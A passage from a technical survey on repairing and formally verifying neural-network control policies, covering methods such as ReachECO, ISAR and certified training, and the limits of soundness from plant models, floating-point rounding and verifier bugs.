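Changing one of a policy's actions sends the system into different states, where the policy may fail for another reason. A repair therefore has to include the decisions that follow the changed one. Engineers usually don't know the losing set, which is the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable. When they do, they need to check only that each action keeps the system out of it.

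### ReachECO

Kresse and colleagues' repair method, ReachECO, uses their backward search to find the faulty decision and derives the necessary changes from the failed analysis. It repairs their grid policies, which give one fixed action in each cell of the state space. These policies are "differentiable weightless controllers", which can be trained with gradient descent like ordinary networks but end up as digital circuits made of small lookup tables. Learned thresholds form the cells by dividing the range of each state variable into intervals. In docking, 161 thresholds on each of four variables produce 162⁴ cells, or about 690 million.

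ReachECO alternates between analysing the policy forwards and searching backwards for a repair:

1. Compute the boxes of states that the system can enter at the next step, and cut them at cell boundaries so that the policy gives a single action in each box.
2. Stop if the motion from some box may touch the unsafe set, or if its successors may include a state already known to be losing.
3. Try other actions from that box. An action qualifies only if every box it leads to also has a safe action, and so on for the required number of steps, which is one at first.
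4. If no action qualifies, go back to the box that led there and require one more safe step.
5. Once every failure has a safe alternative, choose the new actions and resume the forward analysis at the earliest step they affect.

In the braking example, the search would step back until it reached the decision made 26 m from the obstacle, where braking still works. By then the search would require 15 safe steps in a row.

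The choice in step 5 can be difficult because different failures may require conflicting actions in the same cell. Suppose two boxes lie in one cell, and the system is safe from the first only if it steers left and from the second only if it steers right. ReachECO then goes back another step for one of the boxes and looks for an earlier action that avoids the conflict. It also records every safe alternative it finds, instead of only the first, to make it easier to find one action that works for all the boxes in a cell.

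A constraint solver then looks for one action per cell that meets all the demands. It spends at most 60 seconds bringing these actions closer to the original policy's, then accepts the best solution found. Demands on the starting states can't move back any further, so if they conflict, the verdict is "unknown".

The finished patch contains, for each changed cell, a test for that cell and a stored correction to the action there. It resembles REASSURE's patch but needs no ramps, because a grid policy's output already jumps at cell boundaries. The policy's output is unchanged outside the changed cells.

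### What the guarantees assume

Kresse and colleagues proved three results about ReachECO:

- **Soundness:** a policy that ReachECO returns as repaired is safe for the stated number of steps, or forever if the computed set has stopped growing. This assumes that the bounds on the plant's motion really enclose it.
- **Termination:** ReachECO always stops, provided that the grid, the list of actions and the time span are finite and that the solver finds a repair whenever one exists.
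- **Relative completeness:** if some policy on the same grid would pass the same analysis, ReachECO finds a certified policy. This requires it to try every action and the solver not to run out of time.

In outline, ReachECO terminates because each failure adds a requirement that the current policy doesn't meet, and only finitely many policies exist. But the number of policies can be too large to give a useful limit on running time. In the cruise-control test below, the grid has 82 × 82 cells, so even one alternative action per cell allows about 10²⁰²⁴ policies.

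Completeness is "relative" because the analysis may be unable to certify a safe policy if its bounds are too loose or the grid is too coarse. In the experiments, ReachECO also tried only a few selected actions, so the guarantee holds there only if those include the actions of some certifiable policy.

### Cruise control

In the first test, a car had to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that moved at constant speed. Five trained policies crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and certified them as safe for all time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The simulated car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times as hard as a real car, so the test compares methods but isn't evidence about road safety.

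Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with several alternatives, some of which they applied to an ordinary ReLU network trained for the same task. The actions range from −1 to 1.

| Method | Losing set given | Certified | Time | States changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% | 0.036 |
| Supervised retraining, grid policy | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% | 0.324 |
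| Supervised retraining, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE patch, ReLU network | Yes | Not checked | 88 s (repair only) | 1% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% | 0.057 |
| Reward-based fine-tuning, ReLU network | No | No | 47 s (repair only) | 41% | 0.151 |

The "states changed" column counts every state in which the action differs by more than 0.000001. Retraining shifts most outputs at least slightly, so its count is high even where the shifts have no practical effect. On average, retraining the ReLU network changed the policy no more than ReachECO did. ReachECO changed a few states by about 0.44 each, while retraining changed many by about 0.08 each. Small changes may matter little for performance, but they can still invalidate earlier proofs, so the number of changed states is the more relevant measure for preserving proofs.

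Reward-based fine-tuning did not produce a policy worth verifying. Kresse and colleagues trained the ReLU network for another 200,000 steps in five runs, with a reward for keeping its distance. They tested the policy at ten points in each run, and every version crashed from some starting states close to the losing set.

The REASSURE patch changed the least, partly because the ReLU network was safer than most of the grid policies to begin with. But the patched network was never certified, because NCubeV, the verifier that had identified the unsafe regions, doesn't support the structure the patch gave the network. A team that plans to patch a network should first check that its verifier supports the patched form.

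### Car2D and docking

The other two tests were Car2D, a task with nonlinear car dynamics, and the docking problem. The Car2D policy is the one that behaved safely in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification at the third step. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 of the policy's 40,000 cells, and the new policy passed verification after 42 seconds. Most of the searches went only one step ahead, and seven had to go three steps ahead. There was also no need to find out whether the original violation was real, since changing a few rarely visited cells was enough to get a certificate.

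One of the three docking policies needed no repair. Another was safe in every simulated run but still needed changes to five cells. The third broke the speed limit in 24% of simulated runs from the starting region. ReachECO changed 3,309 of that policy's cells, and repair and verification together took 65 minutes.

Those 3,309 cells are less than 0.001% of the grid, but this share understates the repair, because the deputy never enters most of the 690 million cells. In the circuit, the patch takes about 6,400 lookup tables and the whole original controller about 6,900, so the repair nearly doubled the controller's size. Without the reachability analysis, the patch would have had to cover every cell from which a single step might break the limit, which would have taken at least 87,000 lookup tables for any of the three policies.

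### Where ReachECO stops working

The test systems have only two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more variables the most important remaining problem. They also wrote separate bounds on the plant's motion for each system, so applying the method to a new plant requires writing new bounds.

Repair is also harder when it requires looking many steps ahead. With 11 possible actions and 11 steps, there are up to 285 billion action sequences. ReachECO could not search that many for cruise control with large starting gaps, so without the losing set it tried only full braking. In docking, the alternatives came from a hand-written backup controller that heads for the docking point at 0.15 m/s. In both cases the designers already knew roughly what a safe response would be. Without that knowledge, a repair that needs to look many steps ahead may be infeasible.

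ReachECO also can't repair an ordinary neural network. A team whose ReLU policy fails would have to train a grid policy to replace it, which is a redesign, before making local repairs.

### Protecting what the verifier has already proved

Lu and colleagues developed ISAR for ordinary networks and first described it in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023). It changes the weights but rejects any change that damages protected behavior. ISAR verifies each region of starting states and simulates 100 runs from each. It protects the regions that passed verification and tries to repair those in which a simulated run failed.

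Each run gets a score that is negative if the run fails. The underwater vehicle, for example, has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds, and its score is its smallest distance from either limit. ISAR starts with the failing region whose average score is highest, since it is probably the easiest to fix. It adds small random changes to all the weights and usually keeps them if they raise the average score in that region. The objective also includes the logarithm of the scores in protected regions, which falls steeply as any run there comes close to failing.

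This procedure, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse result, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. ISAR adds a rule that no sampled run from a protected region may fail. Repaired regions become protected too, and the verifier checks every region again at the end.

| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | 2,000 | 900 |
| Verified before and after | 141 and 173 | 366 and 469 |
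| With a failed run before and after | 896 and 166 | 523 and 410 |
| Verified regions lost | 0 | 0 |
| Verified regions lost without the protection | 9 | 29 |
| Repair time with and without the protection | 1,560 s and 27 s | 360 s and 15 s |

Lu and colleagues report that ISAR repaired 730 regions for the underwater vehicle, or 81% of those that had failed. They count a region as repaired when none of its 100 sampled runs still fails, which at 95% confidence rules out only failure rates above about 3%. The number of verified regions rose by 32, so at most 32 of the 730 have been proved to meet the specification.

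ISAR does not protect regions that look safe in simulation but lack a proof. On mountain car, it repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 had failures afterwards. All the verified regions still passed, so the ten extra failing regions must be among the 11 that had no failed runs before the repair but that the verifier couldn't certify.

Even for verified regions, the rule protects only the sampled runs. Every verified region passed again in these two tests, but the method does not guarantee that result. The final verification is therefore essential, and it takes far longer than the repair. Lu and colleagues report an average of 360 seconds per region for the underwater vehicle, so one pass over all 2,000 regions takes 200 processor-hours. ISAR needs one pass before the repair and another after it.

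### Repairing a certificate when the surroundings change

A certified policy can also need repair because the requirement has changed. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers systems, such as mining vehicles, that meet a new, permanent obstacle after deployment. The barrier function that proved the system safe doesn't treat the obstacle as unsafe, so the old proof no longer covers the whole requirement.

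Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle with some margin. Outside the box they keep the old policy and barrier function, and inside it they look for a new barrier function. Much of the old proof remains valid because a barrier condition compares each state only with its successor. Steps that cross the edge of the box need a separate check, because one function applies before the step and the other after it. This check must show that no such step takes the system from a barrier value of zero or less to a positive one.

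The method first tries the smallest change, which is to keep the policy fixed and use a linear program to adjust the old barrier network inside the box. If that fails, it adjusts the policy and the barrier network together inside the box. As a last resort, it retrains both, still only inside the box.

In tests on four systems with five new obstacles, local repair worked in every case and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining everything from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. Some loss is expected, because a system that used to pass through the obstacle's position now has to go around it.

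## Deciding whether a pass can be relied on

A pass means that the policy meets the specification, provided that the plant behaves like its model, the deployed network computes what the verifier assumed, and the verifier made no mistake. A reviewer should check the specification first, because a correct proof of the wrong requirement is useless, and then the plant model, the arithmetic, the verifier, and whether the deployed machine matches what was verified.

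### The specification

Proving properties of a network's individual outputs does not establish that the system it controls is safe, as ACAS Xu shows. Verifiers have settled all ten requirements that Katz and colleagues set for its networks, but these concern single pieces of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids the other aircraft. They worked backwards from collisions through a version of the system with states rounded to a grid, and refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks also led to a collision.

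Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience, ideal turns and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions all favor the system, so they don't explain the collisions.

In the 2026 ARCH-COMP, one verdict on the related VerticalCAS system depends on which accelerations the pilot is assumed to choose. The specification requires more than 100 feet of separation for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but Sasaki and colleagues let tools that can't handle all the choices assume a single strategy. At an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the system passes if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration but fails if the pilot always picks the worst, so it fails the specification as written.

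The two pilots differ very little. Suppose the advice is "do not descend" from the first second. The pilot may then pull up at between a quarter and a third of gravity. From 129 feet above the intruder, the benchmark's equations give these separations:

| Time | Middle response (7/24 of gravity) | Weakest response (1/4 of gravity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 111.2 ft | 110.5 ft |
| 2 s | 102.8 ft | 100.1 ft |
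| 3 s | 103.8 ft | 97.7 ft |

A difference of 1.3 feet per second squared is enough to change the verdict.

The starting scenario also needs checking. All four tools verified the adaptive cruise controller, but only for a lead car with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². The car in the earlier braking example could brake four times as hard, and the certificate doesn't cover a lead car that brakes that hard.

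A written specification can contain errors that would not stop a verifier from running. The published description of VerticalCAS lists advisories to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound and presumably means feet per minute. It also states that the time to conflict falls by one each second, but in its equation the time rises. CORA's plots show the time counting down, so its team evidently used the intended version.

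ARCH-COMP still distributes its specifications as plain text, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a standard machine-readable format would help. Manganaris and colleagues describe one candidate language, signal temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually" with explicit time limits. It can also measure the margin by which a trajectory meets or misses a requirement, so a reviewer can see whether a policy passes comfortably or barely.

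### The plant model

The single-pendulum policy passes when its torque is updated every 0.05 seconds but fails when the torque is updated continuously, as in immrax. In immrax's counterexample, the pendulum starts at the upper corner of the starting set, 1.175 radians from upright and moving at 0.2 radians per second. After half a second, it is not within the required 1 radian of upright.

Both verdicts are correct for the loops the tools analyzed. If an engineer moved this policy to a faster processor and updated the torque every millisecond, the certificate would no longer apply, and the system would be closer to the loop that fails. A reviewer could easily miss this because more frequent control sounds like an improvement.

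The way a model represents time can also hide a violation. ARCH-COMP derives its discrete-time models by forward Euler integration, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. For example, if a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its value, an Euler model with steps of 0.05 seconds reaches 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, after one second, while the true value is about 2.72. If the limit is 2.7, a verifier could correctly prove that the model is safe even though the real system isn't.

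A proof may also cover only some of the possible disturbances. The unicycle benchmark includes an unknown error of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration. The JuliaReach team treated this error as constant during each run, although the specification gives only its range and a real disturbance can vary. The assumption hardly matters here, because the error can change the speed by at most 1 mm/s over ten seconds. But for a drone in gusty wind, a proof that assumed a constant wind would leave out the most dangerous cases.

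### The arithmetic

Most verifiers analyze a network that computes with real numbers, whereas a processor rounds nearly every result. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so above 2²⁴ it can't represent odd numbers. The sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

therefore comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and as 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this sum as a hidden switch in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, each against a switch that triggers at a different precision from the verifier's own, and no configuration reliably detected the switch.

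The order of additions matters too, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). Another of their networks was 0.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when the same processor handled ten at a time. All the verifiers detected this switch but missed a harder one, though it did not trigger in any of the environments tested.

A proof computed in exact arithmetic can still be wrong about the deployed network, because the network rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) demonstrated this with a certifier that uses exact fractions and that other researchers had formally verified. The certifier bounds how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. It certifies an image if the winning score leads by more than the largest change that the permitted alterations could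 cause.

Murray added one million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit-recognition network, and adjusted the next layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But near one million, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.3 is rounded to 1,000,000.3125, and the rounding error remains after the million is subtracted. The certifier certified that no permitted alteration would change the network's answer for 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray found such an alteration for 24 of them. On a harder set of color images, the same attack refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

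These are deliberate attacks, and ordinary networks did much better. In the three networks that Murray left unmodified, a search found false certificates only for alterations of at most about two millionths, and none at the usual sizes. Rounding is therefore a smaller risk for a team that trained its own policy than for one that received a policy from an untrusted supplier.

The team should still compare the rounding error with the proof's margin. At 100 m, neighboring 32-bit numbers are less than 0.01 mm apart, so rounding the position matters little next to the 7 mm/s margin in the docking problem. Rounding inside the network needs a separate bound. For classifiers, Murray computes a bound that holds for every permitted input and adds it to the lead the winning score must have. For a control policy, the closed-loop analysis can include the bound as an extra error in each action.

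When a policy chooses from a list of actions, a tiny rounding error can change the choice if two scores are nearly equal. For VerticalCAS, CROWN-Reach checks at every step that only one advisory is possible. The result still holds under rounding if the highest score exceeds the next highest by more than the rounding error.

Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to follow the precision, rounding rules and order of operations of the deployed system. This is feasible if the system always computes in the same order, as a simple embedded processor can, but much harder if the hardware changes the order from run to run.

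### The verifier

A verifier is a large program, and a bug can make it report a false property as proved. Developers usually find such bugs by comparing results from different tools, but this fails on hard problems where one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong outputs at chosen inputs that the usual counterexample searches would find hard to detect. This left 206 hidden counterexamples, so any "verified" verdict on those problems had to be wrong. Versions of α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou each gave such verdicts.

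The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from one bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. For layers that average neighboring values, the library treated the averaging windows as if they never overlapped. When they did overlap, it gave invalid bounds without a warning. The library's developers have fixed the bug. The cause of the errors in the 2023 version of Marabou remains unknown.

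None of the tools wrongly verified a plain fully connected network, the kind that most control benchmarks use. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since only 31 of the hidden counterexamples were in such networks.

Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence if they share code. CROWN-Reach and α,β-CROWN both use auto_LiRPA, so a bug in that library could affect both results. CORA and JuliaReach have separate code and are written in different languages, so a policy that passes both has stronger support.

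Sometimes the tools disagree because the correct answer depends on the hardware. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report counterexamples that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the contest twice, first accepting only counterexamples that worked on the evaluation machine, then also accepting those that fell short of a violation by up to one millionth. Accepting a counterexample turns every "verified" verdict on the same problem into an error. Under the second scoring, the number of answers counted as wrong or missing a counterexample rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. A property that holds by less than one millionth is therefore a poor basis for deployment, whatever verdict a tool gives.

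### Proofs that a small program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To make a "verified" verdict just as easy to check, some verifiers output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of these proofs, a tree that records how the verifier split the problem, with a list of multipliers for each final piece.

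The small network from earlier sections, u = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), shows how the multipliers work. To prove u ≤ 1.5 on [−1, 1], the verifier assumes a violation, u ≥ 1.5, and splits on the sign of x. For x ≤ 0 the network computes u = x + 1, so a violation would have to satisfy three inequalities:

u − x ≤ 1

x ≤ 0

−u ≤ −1.5

Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so this piece contains no violation. For x ≥ 0 the network gives u ≤ 1, and adding −u ≤ −1.5 leads to the same contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that the two pieces cover all of [−1, 1] and that the sums are right, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers.

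The checker's arithmetic also matters. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the checker built into Marabou uses floating-point numbers, so researchers wrote a separate one in Imandra, a language in which they could also prove the checker correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the Imandra checker the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also uses exact fractions and proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers.

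Proofs can get very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units, and that proofs for even small networks may need a lot of memory.

The alternative is to prove the verifier itself correct, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* considers close to infeasible for a mature tool. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) uses the programming language Dafny to do this for one component of the verifier VeRAPAk. The component divides the problem into pieces, and a bug that dropped one would leave some inputs unchecked.

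Dafny in turn relies on a general-purpose solver called z3. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in five solvers and three proof checkers. In some cases, z3 reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. Another error was that one of the five solvers produced valid proofs of the wrong problem, so a reviewer should also confirm that a proof refers to the actual network and specification.

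Philipp's project has AI agents write checkers along with machine-checked proofs that the checkers are correct. The proof for one checker did not at first cover its final message, so a test version with its exit commands swapped passed formal verification and then printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The project has since extended the proof to include the message.

These proof formats cover questions about a network or a logical formula, but a closed-loop proof also involves the plant. Barrier functions and inductive sets offer some of the same benefit, because a second verifier can check that they meet their conditions without repeating the search that produced them.

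### From the model to the machine

Once the proof itself is sound, the reviewer has to compare its assumptions with the real system. Delay is a common difference, because sensors, computation and motors all take time. In the halving example, the policy subtracts half the current state at each step. Suppose instead that every action is based on the state three steps earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·x(t−3)

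If the state has been 1 up to the start, the delay makes it oscillate with growing amplitude and exceed the limit of 2 at step 26, even though the system is provably safe forever without the delay.

A delay has a more immediate effect in VerticalCAS. If the pilot descending at 22.5 feet per second does nothing for one second and then pulls up as hard as the model allows, separation falls to about 83 feet. Neither pilot strategy in the competition includes such a pause.

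A proof can cover disturbances and delays if the model includes them. If a push of up to d is added to the halving system at each step, the state can't exceed the larger of 1 and 2d, so the limit of 2 holds for any push up to 1. Calculating this tolerance is useful because engineers can compare it with measurements from the real machine.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested this match on hardware in *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*. They trained a dozen networks to steer a small car using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The verification tools could handle about 40 beams, while a typical scan has 1,081. When the real surroundings were similar to the model, verification correlated strongly with safe driving. But the real lidar had faults that the model did not include, and the certificates did not apply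 when these occurred.

For a camera-based policy, the match depends on how large its estimation errors can be. In their taxiing study, Lin and colleagues set the limit on position and heading errors by measuring them on a test set of runway images from the X-Plane flight simulator. They then asked whether an aircraft that starts on the centerline at 5 m/s could leave the runway within 20 seconds if the errors were always as harmful as the limit allows.

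The controller kept the aircraft on the runway with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the measured errors, but failed at 99.7%. Changing how strongly it reacts to position and heading errors made it safe at 99.7% too. The method uses a grid with points 22 cm apart across the runway, so the exact threshold is probably less certain than it appears.

Even at 99.68% coverage, errors above the limit could be frequent. If the camera took ten images per second and each independently had a 0.32% chance of producing such an error, the chance of at least one in 20 seconds would be about 47%. One such error might not push the aircraft off the runway, and real errors are rarely as harmful as the worst case, but the proof no longer applies once an error exceeds the limit. The limit also comes from simulated images, so a team would have to measure the errors again with the real camera, in all the light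 and weather they expect.

Lin and colleagues also studied a simulated rover whose position estimate worsens in the dark, by up to 10 cm per second along each axis, until the rover turns on its headlights. They used the analysis to decide when the lights must come on. For a conventional controller, they compared the results with 10,000 random runs from each starting state on a grid. The random runs missed many states from which the worst errors would cause a collision.

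### What aviation approval requires

A certificate is evidence for an approval, and the regulator decides what else the approval needs. In aviation, the main software standard is DO-178C. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, requires developers to justify that their method is sound and to describe and justify every assumption. Developers must also qualify a verification tool if it replaces a required check and nobody independently checks its output. If a small program can check the tool's proofs, developers could qualify that program instead of the whole verifier.

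Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which is not possible for individual weights in a trained network. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and verify the trained model. Developers must verify the model again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware, where the arithmetic can differ. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. It could therefore apply to a network trained to imitate a lookup table, as in ACAS Xu, but not to most policies in this field.

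In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in operation. A proof made after training applies only to fixed systems, because each further update would change the network that was verified.

Any later change raises the question of which parts of the evidence still hold. The technical side of the answer follows from what each proof depends on:

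| Change | What has to be redone |
|---|---|
| New weights, from retraining or repair | Every proof that involves the changed part of the policy |
| New number format, processor or software library | The bound on rounding error, and the closed-loop proof if the bound exceeds what it allows |
| Different control rate or longer delay | The closed-loop proof, but not checks of single decisions |
| Different mass, motors or operating area | The model or starting set, and the closed-loop proof |
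| New camera or image network | The error measurements, and the closed-loop proof if the errors exceed the old limit |
| Bug found in the verifier | Every proof the bug could affect, unless an independent checker has confirmed it |

European approval rules class a change to an aircraft's design as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on matters such as reliability and operational characteristics, and class all other changes as major. Retraining a control policy can change how the aircraft flies, so it would be hard to class as minor even if the new policy passed the same verification again.

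## What the loop costs, and when another approach is cheaper

The price of a certificate includes every failed attempt that came before it. A simple model estimates the total from four numbers: T, the time to train a policy; V, the time to verify it; D, the time to diagnose a failure and decide what to change; and p, the chance that a newly trained policy passes. If every round has the same chance p, independently of the others, the team needs 1/p rounds on average, and all but the last of them fail. The expected cost is therefore

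(T + V)/p + D·(1/p − 1)

In a hypothetical project, training takes 5 hours, verification takes 4 hours, and diagnosing a failure takes 16 hours, or two working days. At p = 0.25, the team goes through four rounds on average, three of which fail, so the expected total time is 4 × 9 + 3 × 16 = 84 hours.

| Change | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None (p = 0.25) | 84 hours |
| Verification takes half as long | 76 hours |
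| Training takes half as long | 74 hours |
| Diagnosis takes half as long | 60 hours |
| The chance of passing doubles to 0.5 | 34 hours |

Halving the verification time saves only 8 hours, while doubling the chance of passing saves 50. Rewriting the formula as (T + V + D)/p − D shows why, because p divides the sum of all three times. By the same formula, raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 saves time overall as long as it adds less than T + V + D, or 25 hours, to each round. In this example, a training method that doubled the chance of passing would be worth using even if it took 29 hours instead of 5.

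### Where the model breaks

Real rounds are not independent. A good diagnosis raises the chance that the next policy passes, as happened with the docking redesign. But if no policy can meet the specification, p stays at zero until someone changes it.

The team also doesn't know p in advance, which raises the expected time. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The average is still 0.25, but the expected number of rounds is (10 + 2.5)/2 = 6.25 instead of 4, and the expected time is 140 hours instead of 84. After three failures in a row, the probability that p is 0.1 rises from 50% to 77%, and the expected time to continue until success is about 191 hours. Early failures are therefore a reason to reconsider the whole approach, regardless of the time already spent.

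Verification time also depends on the verdict. A verifier often finds a counterexample within minutes, but an undecided run uses its whole time limit. Suppose a successful proof takes 4 hours and the limit is 24. If the three failed rounds all end undecided, verification takes 3 × 24 + 4 = 76 hours instead of 16, and the total rises from 84 hours to 144. If all three end with a quick counterexample, the total is about 72 hours. A shorter limit reduces the time lost to undecided runs but may stop a proof that was about to succeed.

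An hour of training or verification also costs less than an hour of diagnosis, because computers can run overnight and in parallel, while diagnosis takes an engineer's time. A team with spare computers could train and verify four policies at once. If p = 0.25 and the results are independent, the team has a 68% chance of getting at least one policy that passes in 9 hours, without any diagnosis.

### What the formula leaves out

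This accounting leaves out lost performance. A redesign may shrink the network, as it did for docking, and a smaller network may fly less efficiently every time the system runs. If a smaller policy used 2% more fuel per flight, the extra fuel over 10,000 flights would be enough for another 200 flights with the original policy.

The formula also covers only the work up to the first pass, but a policy in service may need updates. If a team updates its policy every month and each update has an even chance of passing, the loop takes 12 × 34 = 408 hours a year, almost five times the 84 hours spent on the first certificate.

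### Reusing an earlier proof

When an update changes the weights only slightly, much of the old proof's structure can still be useful. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the splits made by branch and bound. It starts with the final pieces of the old proof, so it skips most of the failed attempts to bound larger ones. It also removes splits that did little to improve the bounds.

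IVAN computes new bounds for every piece from the new weights, so the new proof is as sound as one made from scratch. If a piece no longer passes, IVAN splits it further. In a small example, a verifier bounds nine subproblems if it starts from scratch, five if it starts from the old pieces, and three if it also removes the poor splits. In tests, IVAN was on average 3.8 times as fast as ordinary verification for ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers. The largest speedup was 43 times. The tested updates included quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Retraining that moves the weights much farther would probably make the old splits less useful.

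A different kind of reuse helps when the network stays the same and the query changes. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) have the verifier store combinations of active and inactive units that it has already ruled out. In the small network ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), for example, the first unit can't be inactive while the second is active, because x would have to be both below −1 and above 0. A later query on part of the same input region can skip that combination.

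This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. It suits a team that splits a region after a timeout or shrinks it to try to get a proof. It doesn't help after retraining, because a combination that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones.

Neither method was designed for closed-loop reachability, where one changed action shifts every later set of states. Even if a similar method made verification four times as fast in the illustrative example, the expected time to obtain the first certificate would fall only from 84 to 72 hours. The saving is proportionally larger for routine updates. If an update takes an hour to train and passes at the first attempt, the total time for training and verification falls from 5 hours to 2.

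### Updates that keep the old proof valid

Another option is to restrict retraining so that the old proof stays valid. For each verified property, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, store a range for every unit in the network. The ranges in one layer imply those in the next, and the ranges in the last layer imply the property.

During retraining, their method adds samples from the property's input region and penalizes weight changes that would violate the ranges. If a range is still violated, the method loosens it where the rest of the proof allows, or adjusts the weights. The method preserved every verified property of models trained on four datasets, including ACAS Xu, while ordinary retraining often lost some.

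A team can also certify a range of weights in advance. In the wall example, a vehicle that starts short of the wall never reaches it for any weight w from 1.5 to 2. One calculation covers that interval, so later training can change w within it without a new proof.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this idea to policies that choose from a list of actions, using a method from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025). *SafeAdapt* first lists every state in which some action is unsafe. The policy gives each action a probability, and the system takes the most probable one. If a state has M safe actions and their probabilities add up to more than M/(M + 1), the most probable action must be safe. For example, if three safe actions have a total probability above 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4, while every unsafe action is below 1/4.

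Interval bounds can prove this condition for every set of weights in a box around the original policy's weights. After each training update, SafeAdapt moves any weight outside the box back to its edge.

The researchers tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. They trained a policy on one 4 × 4 map and then adapted it to another. After unrestricted training on the new map, the policy still chose a safe action in 88% of the critical states on the old map, but only 10% of its runs there were safe. With SafeAdapt, both figures stayed at 100%, and the policy learned the new map as well as it did with unrestricted training. On an 8 × 8 map, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task than unrestricted training.

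The guarantee covers only the old task, so the new task needs its own proof. The method also requires a finite list of states with every unsafe action labeled, which a system with continuous positions and speeds doesn't have. The box may also contain no policy that performs the new task well.

### Verification inside training

In the usual retraining loop, training corrects individual counterexamples, but the verifier has to bound the policy's behavior over whole regions. A policy may therefore have no violations left and still be very hard to verify. Li and colleagues also note that training on counterexamples usually needs a specially designed starting point and may produce a network that doesn't suit the verifier.

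Certified training uses the verifier's bounds as the training objective. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) divide the state space into boxes and compute an upper bound on how badly the Lyapunov conditions could fail in each one. Training changes the weights of the policy and the Lyapunov function to lower these bounds. After each pass through the data, the program splits the boxes that still fail.

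For a planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million, and 95.6% of them passed by the end of training. The researchers then gave the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which split the remaining ones further and completed the proof. Their comparison with an earlier method based on counterexamples gives separate times for training and verification:

| System | Counterexamples: training + verification | Certified training: training + verification | Growth of certified region |
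|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min + 33 s | 1.7 min + 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
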